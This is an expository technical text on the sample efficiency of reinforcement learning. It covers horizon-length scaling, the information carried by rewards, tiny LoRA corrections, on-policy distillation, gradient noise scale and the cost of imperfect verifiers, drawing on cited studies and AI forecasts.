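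The third column follows from the second because averaging over a larger batch reduces variance in proportion to the batch size. At $h = 256$, the learner needs about 26 times as many samples per update to get updates as precise as those at $h = 1$, although the horizon is 256 times as long. Beyond $h = 256$, the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Going from 256 to 4,096 multiplies the horizon by 16 and the samples by 15.5.

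The result depends heavily on the ratio of the two traces. If the trace of $\Sigma$ were 1,000 instead of 10, the 256-fold horizon would add only 25% to the cost. If both traces were 1, it would multiply the cost by 255, almost exactly as the linear rule predicts. The ratio also changes as the policy improves. For all but the shortest horizons, the number of time steps over a whole training run should still be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to $h$, but both amounts depend on the network and the target score.

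### The digit experiment

Hilton and colleagues tested the prediction on a version of the digit task that satisfies its assumptions. Each time step brings a new random digit, and there are no episode boundaries. They made the algorithm also credit each reward to all earlier guesses, with a discount set by $h$. They tried ten values of $h$ from 1 to 256 and networks spanning a 512-fold range of sizes, then counted the time steps each needed to reach 99% accuracy on the training images.

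The counts mostly lay close to a straight line with an intercept, as predicted. The fit was worse for short horizons and for larger networks. At very short horizons, the number of steps fell as the horizon grew, contrary to the theory. Hilton and colleagues suspected poorly tuned settings, perhaps the learning-rate schedule or the reward rescaling. They had also made the smallest batch size proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, and wrote afterwards that a constant plus a multiple of $h$ would have made more theoretical sense.

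The experiment confirms that the argument holds for a variant of PPO as well as for the simple policy gradient in the derivation. It is much weaker evidence about other tasks, because Hilton and colleagues chose this one to make the assumptions true. In this task, the best horizon is always one step, because looking further ahead adds noise and no information. In StarPilot, a shot may take several frames to reach an enemy, so a learner with a horizon of one frame would never connect the shot with the hit. A longer horizon would still add noise there, but it would also let the learner make that connection.

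Rewards in real tasks are also correlated. One lucky escape in a game can raise all the rewards that follow it, and the variance of a sum of $h$ fully correlated rewards grows with $h^2$ instead of $h$. So with delayed rewards, a longer horizon could require more training than the formula predicts. Also, in the digit task, even a network that guesses at random is right one time in ten, so the learner always has some rewards to learn from.

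Hilton and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They were unsure whether the fixed part of the cost is small enough to ignore in any realistic task. They also suggested that the discount factor sets only an upper limit on the horizon that matters, and that this horizon may lengthen during training as the learner moves on to skills with slower feedback. Their measurements on real games support some kind of large multiplier. A network trained on the game Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size trained on digits with $h = 1$, but those tasks differ in many ways besides the horizon.

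### Learning long tasks from short ones

A forecaster who knew the exact cost of learning over a given horizon would still have to decide which horizon a task requires. Cotra listed several reasons why it could be much shorter than the task itself. People can reward a good intermediate step without waiting for the final result, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills learned on small problems, such as the rules of arithmetic, also carry over to large ones.

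A long task may also contain very little that needs long experience to learn. Cotra imagined a simulated body with many muscles that earns a reward only for moving left for 10,000 time steps. Working out how to move is complicated, but the feedback is quick. The feedback on which direction to take is slow, but there is only one simple fact to learn. If $N$ data points have a horizon of 1 and $M$ have a horizon of 10,000, the average horizon is

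$$\frac{N \times 1 + M \times 10{,}000}{N + M}$$

If one data point in a thousand is the long kind, the average is about 11 steps. She thought OpenAI Five, a program that beat human champions at Dota 2, might be a real example. Games lasted about 20 minutes, but the program trained with a horizon of about two minutes. It won largely through fast, precise combat, and its strategy over the whole game was only mediocre.

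But the average is very sensitive to the mix of horizons. Cotra also considered a model in which a fraction $q$ of the data has a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder has the next longer horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. With tenfold steps and $q = 0.8$, 80% of the data has a horizon of 1 second, 16% has 10 seconds and 3.2% has 100 seconds, and the average horizon is 15 minutes. With $q = 0.2$, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody knows the right value of $q$, or whether the mix follows this pattern at all, so a linear formula that uses this average can produce widely different forecasts.

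*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an analysis from the research organisation Epoch, reached a similar conclusion. It defines the hypothesis as the claim that training compute equals the horizon multiplied by a power of the model's size, with the same exponent for every task. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so the hypothesis implies that the training compute for these tasks differs by up to eight orders of magnitude.

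The author mainly objects that the horizon depends on the training method as well as the task. A curriculum starts with easy versions of a task and makes them harder. Transfer learning starts from a network that has already been trained on something else. Either can move most of the training to short horizons, leaving only a small amount of data with slow feedback. Large language models are already trained this way, first on predicting single tokens and later on ratings of whole answers. People who learn to run a company probably also get much of their feedback within days, in meetings and negotiations.

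The horizon factor is also hard to measure. Comparing horizons under the hypothesis requires a common exponent for model size, but published exponents differ widely between kinds of data. The Epoch author suspects that many are wrong, because a leading laboratory's earlier measurement for language proved inaccurate when another team repeated it more carefully. If experts can misjudge the exponent on tasks they can run, an estimate of the horizon factor for a task nobody has trained on is largely guesswork.

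The analysis does not refute the linear rule for direct training without a curriculum or transfer. Its author thought the theoretical evidence weakly supported the rule in that case, and suggested dividing a training run into phases and applying the rule to each. That would be a reasonable use of the rule, but the author had not tested it.

### Tasks that get easier with length

In *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern questions whether longer tasks are harder at all. Gwern points out that many theoretical bounds measure regret, the total shortfall from the best possible strategy. Regret can only grow with more steps, because each step is another chance to fall short. But the best strategy may earn more reward when it has more time, so a learner can fall further short of it and still do better than before.

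Extra time also lets a player recover from mistakes. A chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game to an opponent they would beat in a slow one. A Go player limited to 70 moves would have to try risky invasions instead of building up a small advantage. A language model often solves a mathematics problem more reliably when it writes out its working, although this takes many more time steps than printing an answer. In each case, a longer episode makes success more likely, which gives the learner more successes to learn from.

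Another of Gwern's examples is a program that plays 1,000 games of noughts and crosses in a row and then receives one reward, the number of points it won. Gwern does not expect this to be much harder to learn than a single game. For a simple policy-gradient learner, that is true only if difficulty is measured in episodes rather than games. The result of each game is mixed with 999 others, so the advantage assigned to any move has about 1,000 times the variance, but each episode also provides 1,000 games' worth of moves to average over. The learner therefore needs about as many episodes as it would for single games, which means about 1,000 times as many games. A good value function could remove the need for many of these extra games if its estimates after each game showed whether the expected total had gone up.

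Gwern also cites OpenAI Five, which learned to fight a powerful monster early in the game for an item that revives a dead player. The team loses health and time in the fight, and the item may not help until 20 or 30 minutes later, far beyond the horizon used in training. Perhaps the value function learned to associate holding the item with winning, so its forecast rose as soon as the team picked the item up. If so, the program never had to connect the fight directly with an event half an hour later.

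These examples suggest that duration alone doesn't determine difficulty. They don't show that long horizons generally need little training, and Gwern acknowledges that the question is hard to answer even qualitatively. He proposes testing it in small artificial worlds, where a program would vary only how far back the rewarded sequence of actions reaches and measure the number of episodes needed at each length.

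### How the forecasts have fared

The forecast built on Cotra's formula put the arrival of transformative AI around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges that about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to underestimated growth in effective compute rather than to the horizon. Cotra had expected better algorithms to have the same effect as about 30% more compute each year, but Epoch later estimated 200%. Together with growth in hardware, spending and the length of training runs, that made effective compute grow 10.7-fold per year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold the forecast had assumed.

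According to the retrospective, the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the shortest and longest estimates roughly cancelled out in Cotra's weighted average. Keeping only the estimate with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But someone who had relied on only the shortest or longest horizon would have got a very different date. The seven orders of magnitude between the short and long estimates correspond to nearly 13 years of growth at the assumed rate, or about 7 years at the rate Epoch measured.

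None of this tests the linear rule, because a forecast can be wrong about the growth of compute and right about how cost depends on the horizon, or the reverse. The most tempting evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, this "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

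The retrospective uses METR's results to judge the horizon categories. It rules out the category based on seconds because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet have not become transformative. This argument confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change to the model during training, whereas METR's is the time a person needs for a task that the finished model can do. A model could learn entirely from feedback on short steps and still complete a day's work by chaining those steps together. Cotra listed this possibility among her reasons for expecting shorter horizons.

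*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 scenario), also connects the two ideas, though Cotra's definition differs somewhat from its own, according to a footnote. It suggests that AI systems struggle with long tasks because their training contains so few of them. Its illustrative guess is that training is 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. That mix fits the idea that long-horizon data is scarce because it is expensive, but it also fits the explanation that companies had only recently begun training models to take long sequences of actions. METR suggested that such training might explain why time horizons had grown faster since 2024.

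Growth rates don't establish whether cost is proportional to horizon length either. Beyond The Last Horizon gives a doubling time of three to seven months for METR's time horizon, which means it grows between 3.3-fold and 16-fold per year. If the horizon grew only because effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year, the cost would be proportional to the horizon raised to a power between about 0.9 and 2. That range includes a linear rule, but at a power of 2, going from a one-hour task to a 100-hour task would multiply the cost by 10,000 instead of 100. Companies also spent the extra compute on larger models and better general training, so these figures don't isolate the cost of length.

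METR's time horizon is an imperfect measure even of what the finished models can do. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer. The 20%, 50% and 80% time horizons also come from a single two-parameter curve, so they are not three independent measurements of how success declines with task length.

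To find the horizon a model learned from, one would need to know how long its training episodes were, when the rewards arrived, which discount factor the training used, and how much of the skill came from earlier training on text. Two models that both complete a ten-hour task half the time could differ in all of these. One may have practised on ten-hour projects scored only at the end, and the other on ten-minute exercises scored after each one.

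## Counting bits of feedback per episode

A model that gets one score after a ten-hour project receives far less feedback for its work than one that gets a score every ten minutes. Information theory can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Dividing the bits of feedback by the number of tokens needed to get it gives a measure of training efficiency, which researchers have compared with that of supervised learning.

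### The information in one reward

Suppose the policy succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its *pass rate*, and a *verifier* (a program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An outcome with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. Weighting success and failure by how often they occur gives the average information in the reward, called its entropy:

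$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is the most a learner can get, on average, from the reward alone. It peaks at 1 bit per attempt when the pass rate $p$ is 0.5. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, while a failure carries only 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. The average is the same at 99%, so a model that already succeeds almost every time needs about 12 attempts to get one bit.

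In the digit task, an untrained network treats all ten digits as equally likely, so a label provides $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. Feedback that a guess is correct provides the same amount, but nine guesses in ten are wrong, and feedback that a guess is wrong provides only 0.15 bits. The average is 0.47 bits per guess, about a seventh of what the label provides.

A language model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward that carries at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token.

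### Ord's comparison with next-token prediction

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this calculation to large language models. He argued that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

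In pre-training, each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 can provide at most roughly 16 bits of information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to around 3 bits once it can also use the context. Ord used 3 bits per token for most of the training run. As a rough check, he assumed that GPT-4 has $10^{12}$ parameters of about 30 bits each and was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is partly luck, because storing each parameter in 16 bits would halve the result, and a network doesn't necessarily fill its storage with useful information.

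For reinforcement learning, Ord started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. Episodes of that length give less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer tasks, he used METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which allowed the model 16 million tokens per task, including those it read. He guessed that a typical task would take about a million output tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

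Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives a shortfall of 30,000 times for the shorter episodes and 3 million times for the longer ones. The low end of Ord's range, 1,000 times, corresponds to episodes of about 300 tokens. The shortfall therefore depends mostly on episode length, and no single number applies to reinforcement learning in general.

Ord noted that these numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubted that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it. He also pointed out that success at a task is nearly always worth knowing about, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. He still thought a ratio of a million probably mattered in practice.

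Ord suggested that reinforcement learning works so well despite the ratio because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that the missing information shows up as a lack of breadth. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. This fits his hypothesis, but a simpler explanation would also fit, which is that the agents practised one game at a time. Even a learner with plenty of feedback about one game would have no reason to become good at others.

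### The effect of the pass rate

Ord argued that long episodes reduce the number of rewards per unit of compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument to the information in each reward, which depends on the pass rate $p$. To remove the effect of episode length, he considered a one-token answer and compared the surprise of seeing the correct label, $-\log_2 p$, with the average information in a right-or-wrong reward, $H(p)$.

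| Pass rate | Bits from the correct label | Average bits from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the top row, where the label carries about 90,000 times as much information as the reward. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, as Patel assumed, most of the compute goes into the rows where a reward carries almost no information, and rewards become competitive with labels only near the end of training.

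The apparent advantage of rewards in the last row comes from an unfair comparison. The second column covers only the case where the label is the answer to which the model gave probability $p$, while the third averages over successes and failures. If both are averages, the label carries at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who knows the label and the guess can work out the reward. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and those probabilities are accurate, the label carries 1.49 bits on average and the reward for a sampled guess carries 0.91. With only two possible answers, the label and the reward carry the same amount, since a wrong guess reveals the right answer.

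Patel's assumption about compute is also doubtful. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% may take as much compute as any earlier improvement, and a chart drawn by error rate would stretch that part of training instead of the beginning. But his main point doesn't depend on the chart. When success is very rare, nearly every reward is a predictable zero, and whole batches of attempts can contain no successes.

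This helps explain why engineers use reinforcement learning on models that can already do some of the task. It also explains why self-play, in which a program plays against a copy of itself, is useful. The two players are evenly matched, so the program wins about half its games and each result carries close to one bit.

The calculation leaves out everything the learner observes apart from the reward. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns a great deal when her company fails, but very little of it from the single fact that it failed. Similarly, a programming agent sees error messages and test results before it gets its final score. A simple policy-gradient method uses these only as context for choosing actions. Another method could also train the model to predict them, and $H(p)$ would not limit what the model learned that way.

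### Efficiency and the slope of the curve

In a later essay, Ord estimated from benchmark charts that performance rises much more slowly with reinforcement learning compute than with pre-training compute, and he linked this to the shortage of information. One reader objected that a constant inefficiency would not explain the slower rise. If reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same result, its curve moves four powers of ten to the right on a logarithmic axis but keeps the same slope. In a power law, this changes the coefficient but not the exponent. For the slope to be shallower, the efficiency of reinforcement learning would have to fall faster during training than that of pre-training.

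Ord accepted this. He replied that he had meant a looser connection between two large effects, and that the lack of information could not explain the whole difference. But he thought that growing episodes might explain part of it. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a separate model that started reinforcement learning directly from a pre-trained base model, answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps $n$, the total number of tokens grows with $n^2$:

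$$\text{compute} \propto 1 + 2 + \dots + n \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in steps, it rises by that amount with every hundredfold increase in compute, so the slope is half as steep. Ord warned that this relied on some large assumptions. The reader agreed with the calculation and noted that the effect would disappear if engineers kept episodes at a fixed length.

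The reader also suggested that efficiency might fall as the pass rate approaches 100%, or as the model overfits to a limited set of training problems. Harder problems would help with the first, and more varied data with the second. So the slope depends on which problems engineers train the model on, and the number of bits per episode at one moment in training is not enough to predict it.

### Thirteen parameters

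A shortage of bits is also hard to reconcile with how quickly reinforcement learning can improve a language model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, says that large gains can appear within ten updates. It proposes that the few bits in a reward are all about the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern details that don't affect success. A few relevant bits are enough for a strong pre-trained model because it needs only a small change to do the task well, whereas learning a language from scratch would take far more bits than rewards provide.

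As evidence, the essay claims that reinforcement learning works better than supervised training on a model's own successful answers, even though the supervised training provides feedback on every token. The essay gives no measurements, and the objective alone can't explain the difference. As in the digit task, a policy-gradient update with rewards of 1 or 0 and no baseline is the same as supervised training on the successful answers. Any advantage of reinforcement learning must come from something else, such as learning from failures or generating new answers more often.

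Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They started from LoRA, a common technique that freezes a network's original weights and trains a small correction to them. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA correction for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million trainable numbers. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ as follows:

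$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the directions in which $W$ has the strongest effect. The $P_i$ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, and many layers can share them, so the whole correction can have as few as one trainable number.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 school-level math problems. With 13 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on the test problems, while supervised training on written solutions reached 83%. With 120 trainable parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

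The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper gives the untrained model's score on this test as 76% in one place and, citing earlier work, 88.2% in another. If the higher score is the right baseline, training 13 parameters added about 3 percentage points instead of 15, and the small supervised corrections made the model worse. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all the parameters were trainable.

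The correction's thirteen 16-bit parameters can hold at most 208 bits. The training run went through the 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass, so its 90,000 rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. Even this sparse feedback contained up to 430 times as much information as the correction could store.

Morris and colleagues explain the result in terms of signal and noise. When a model attempts a problem many times, the features that help tend to occur with higher rewards, so their effects add up over repeated sampling, while the effects of irrelevant variations cancel out. A written solution doesn't indicate which of its parts matter, so a model trained on it has to learn the wording along with the method, and a tiny correction to the model can't store both.

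That hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback type, because the source of the text also differed. The supervised models learned from solutions somebody else had written, while the others learned from their own attempts. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and may only have learned a different style, such as writing longer answers. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for the same performance. All the tests were in mathematics.

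Counting bits led to one successful prediction about capacity. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports that small LoRA corrections match full training in reinforcement learning, as it had expected from the small amount of information in the rewards. But a small correction can still be hard to find. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that reinforcement learning with very few parameters often gives poor results because rewards are sparse. Its remedy is to train a model without the parameter limit first, then use it as a teacher for the TinyLoRA version.

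### Feedback on every token

This kind of teaching, called on-policy distillation, combines features of the two methods. The student model writes an answer, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model then scores every token. The score for a token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_i)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 50% and the student gave it 25%, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. An answer of 7,000 tokens yields 7,000 scores instead of one reward, so a simple count suggests that it carries thousands of times as much feedback.

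Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, found that most of those scores add little. They saved 64 answers that a student model with 1.5 billion parameters gave to one mathematics problem. They then trained copies of the student on the first 128 tokens of each answer, the first 512, and so on up to 7,168. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems hardly improved beyond 1,024 tokens, although the longest answers had seven times as many scored tokens.

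To test whether later tokens were useless or merely repetitive, the researchers divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained the student on one block at a time. The gap between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities shrank by about 92% in the trained block, whichever block it was, so the student could learn from late tokens as well as early ones. The gap also shrank by 46.5% to 70.4% in the blocks the student had not trained on, so much of what one block taught was also available from the others.

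Yao and colleagues used this overlap to reduce compute by picking a random length limit for each batch of answers, usually a short one but occasionally the full 7,168 tokens. In mathematics, their method cut the compute per update to about 45% of the usual amount. Final accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 62.5% for the usual method, a difference of about two correct answers in 280 attempts, so accuracy was effectively unchanged. Stronger cuts lowered it to between 58% and 59%, so the late tokens were not entirely redundant. The saturation experiment used one problem and one small student, so extra tokens may stop helping at a different point elsewhere.

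The savings over ordinary reinforcement learning can also be much smaller than a token count suggests. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads its own finished attempt and the outcome, writes a short list of lessons, and then acts as its own teacher with those lessons added to the prompt. In the paper's account, this feedback grows with the length of the answer, whereas a single reward gives a fixed amount. Yet the method, including the step of writing the lessons, used only about 3.8 times fewer FLOPs than GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem.

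The teacher in this method is the same model, given a description of what went wrong. If the outcome is only success or failure, at most one bit per attempt comes from outside the model, however many tokens the teacher scores. The teacher uses the model's existing knowledge to infer what the outcome implies for each token. The 3.8-fold saving therefore can't come from more outside information, and a count of scored tokens would have predicted a far larger saving.

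### From bits to a number of episodes

A bit count can give a minimum number of episodes. If only one of the $2^{208}$ possible settings of the 13 parameters worked, a learner with no other information would need at least 208 episodes to find it at a 50% pass rate, and about 2,600 at a 1% pass rate. The actual run used 90,000. Many settings probably work nearly as well, so the true minimum may be lower. Nobody knew that 208 bits would be enough until Morris and colleagues had trained the model.

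The bit count also doesn't determine how much of the available information an algorithm uses. In a task with two possible answers, a right-or-wrong reward carries exactly the same information as a label. But if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 10%, the average policy-gradient update is a tenth of the supervised one, as in the digit task. This difference comes entirely from the update rule.

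## Noise in gradients and errors in rewards

With unlimited samples, a learner could follow the average policy-gradient update exactly. A training program must estimate that average from a limited batch of episodes, and the estimate can be far off. Two episodes from the same policy can even push the network in opposite directions. Suppose a card-playing policy makes the same opening move in two games, wins one, and loses the other because its opponent draws better cards. The update from the win makes the move more likely, and the update from the loss makes it less likely.

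This noise can come from luck in the environment, from the policy's random sampling of actions, and from a grader, such as a human rater or a language model, that may give the same answer different scores on different occasions. In supervised learning, the same network, image and label normally produce the same gradient every time, so the noise comes mainly from which examples are in the batch.

### Subtracting a baseline

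Subtracting a baseline from each reward can remove some of the noise without collecting more data. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and action A always earns 10 points while action B always earns 9. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so multiplying by the reward gives an update of +5 when the policy picks A and −4.5 when it picks B. The average is +0.25, which correctly favours A, but the individual updates are about 20 times as large, and half of them make A less likely. With a baseline of 9.5, the update is +0.25 whichever action the policy picks.

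The average stays the same because a baseline $b$ contributes nothing to it:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = b \sum_a \nabla \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting a baseline therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. It can depend on the situation, as in the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning*.

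*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) gives a formula for the baseline with the lowest variance. It is an average of the returns in which episodes with larger gradients count for more:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\, \|\nabla \log \pi\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2\right]}$$

The ordinary expected return is almost as good, according to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and it is easier to estimate. PPO estimates it with a value function, while GRPO uses the average reward of its attempts at the same problem.

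If the program also replaces later rewards with the value function's forecasts, which is called bootstrapping, errors in those forecasts bias the average update. A larger batch reduces variance but not this bias. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found in its experiments that PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO often overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO with larger ones.

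### The largest batch worth using

No baseline can remove the luck from an outcome. Suppose A now wins 55% of games and B wins 45%, with a reward of 1 for a win. With a baseline of 0.5, every update is either +0.25 or −0.25, and the average is only +0.025. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured this imbalance with the *gradient noise scale*:

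$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

$G$ is the true gradient, $|G|^2$ is its squared length, and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradient from one sample. In the example, the variance is 0.0619 and the squared length is 0.000625, so their ratio, the noise scale, is 99 games. With a batch of that size, the noise in the average update is about as large as the true gradient.

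In a batch much smaller than the noise scale, the update is mostly noise, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. In a much larger batch the estimate is already accurate, so extra samples are mostly wasted. McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off and found that it fitted most of their training runs well:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

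The *critical batch size* is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, where $E_{\min}$ is the smallest number of samples, and $S_{\min}$ the smallest number of updates, needed to reach a given performance. The noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten.

| Batch size relative to critical | Updates relative to minimum | Samples relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
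| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

The 2018 experiments compared image classifiers with game-playing agents. The figures below are averages over a training run.

| Task | Unit | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | images | 900 | 200 |
| ImageNet photographs | images | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Seven Atari games | frames | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota 2, one player per side | frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
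| Dota 2, five players per side | frames | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

Noise in the Atari games fell in the same range as in the image tasks, so reinforcement learning was not always noisier than supervised learning. However, game frames and photographs are not equivalent units. Consecutive frames are very similar, so a million of them contain far less independent information than a million photographs.

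A high noise scale doesn't necessarily make training slow. Dota's noise scale was roughly a thousand times Atari's, but Dota agents did not need nearly a thousand times as many updates. The extra computation still has to be paid for, but McCandlish and colleagues took this result to suggest that much of it could run in parallel.

The noise scale also tends to grow during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same. For five-player Dota it started at 100,000 frames, so an estimate from the beginning of the run would have been 1/240 of the average. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the measured critical batch size and the best batch size for methods that learn action values instead of adjusting the policy directly.

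In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same limit in language-model training. They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with eight answers per problem, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They counted how many answers the model had to generate during training to reach 77% on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

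The model needed about 123,000 answers in total at batch sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 answers, while the number of updates fell from 120 to 15 as the batches grew. With batches of 16,384 or 32,768, it needed about 197,000 answers, or 1.6 times as many. These totals are approximate because the researchers tested the model only at intervals. Poor tuning increased the total by about as much as an oversized batch did, since doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate multiplied the total by 1.67.

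Li and colleagues recorded the length of each batch's gradient, which allows an indirect estimate of the noise scale. When noise dominates, doubling the batch should shrink this length to 0.71 of its previous value, and it shrank almost that much with each doubling up to 8,192 answers. From 16,384 to 32,768 answers it shrank only to 0.82, which corresponds to a noise scale of roughly 30,000 answers under the 2018 theory. In a PPO experiment with a different model, learning became less efficient at a batch size somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 answers, so there is no single limit for language models.

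### The cost of random errors in rewards

A verifier that makes mistakes weakens the signal as well as adding noise. Suppose it passes a wrong answer with probability $f_0$ and fails a right one with probability $f_1$, whatever the answer looks like. Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward $\tilde r$ that the verifier gives is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = f_0 + (1 - f_0 - f_1)\, r$$

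Wrong answers earn $f_0$ on average and right answers earn $1 - f_1$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to $J = 1 - f_0 - f_1$. The baseline removes the constant $f_0$, so the expected gradient is multiplied by $J$. If $J$ is positive, the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks. If $J$ is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the reward formula and state its assumptions in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

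The noise scale has the squared gradient in its denominator, so it grows by a factor of $1/J^2$ if the variance stays about the same. An equally accurate update then needs $1/J^2$ times as many samples. The table applies this rule to two invented verifiers and three real ones. The error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems catches only 9–13% of the wrong ones. The model rejects few right answers, so the table sets $f_1$ to zero for it.

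| Verifier | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | $J$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, mild errors | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| Invented, severe errors | 30% | 20% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Model checking its own olympiad answers | 87–91% | 0% (assumed) | 0.09–0.13 | 59–123 times |

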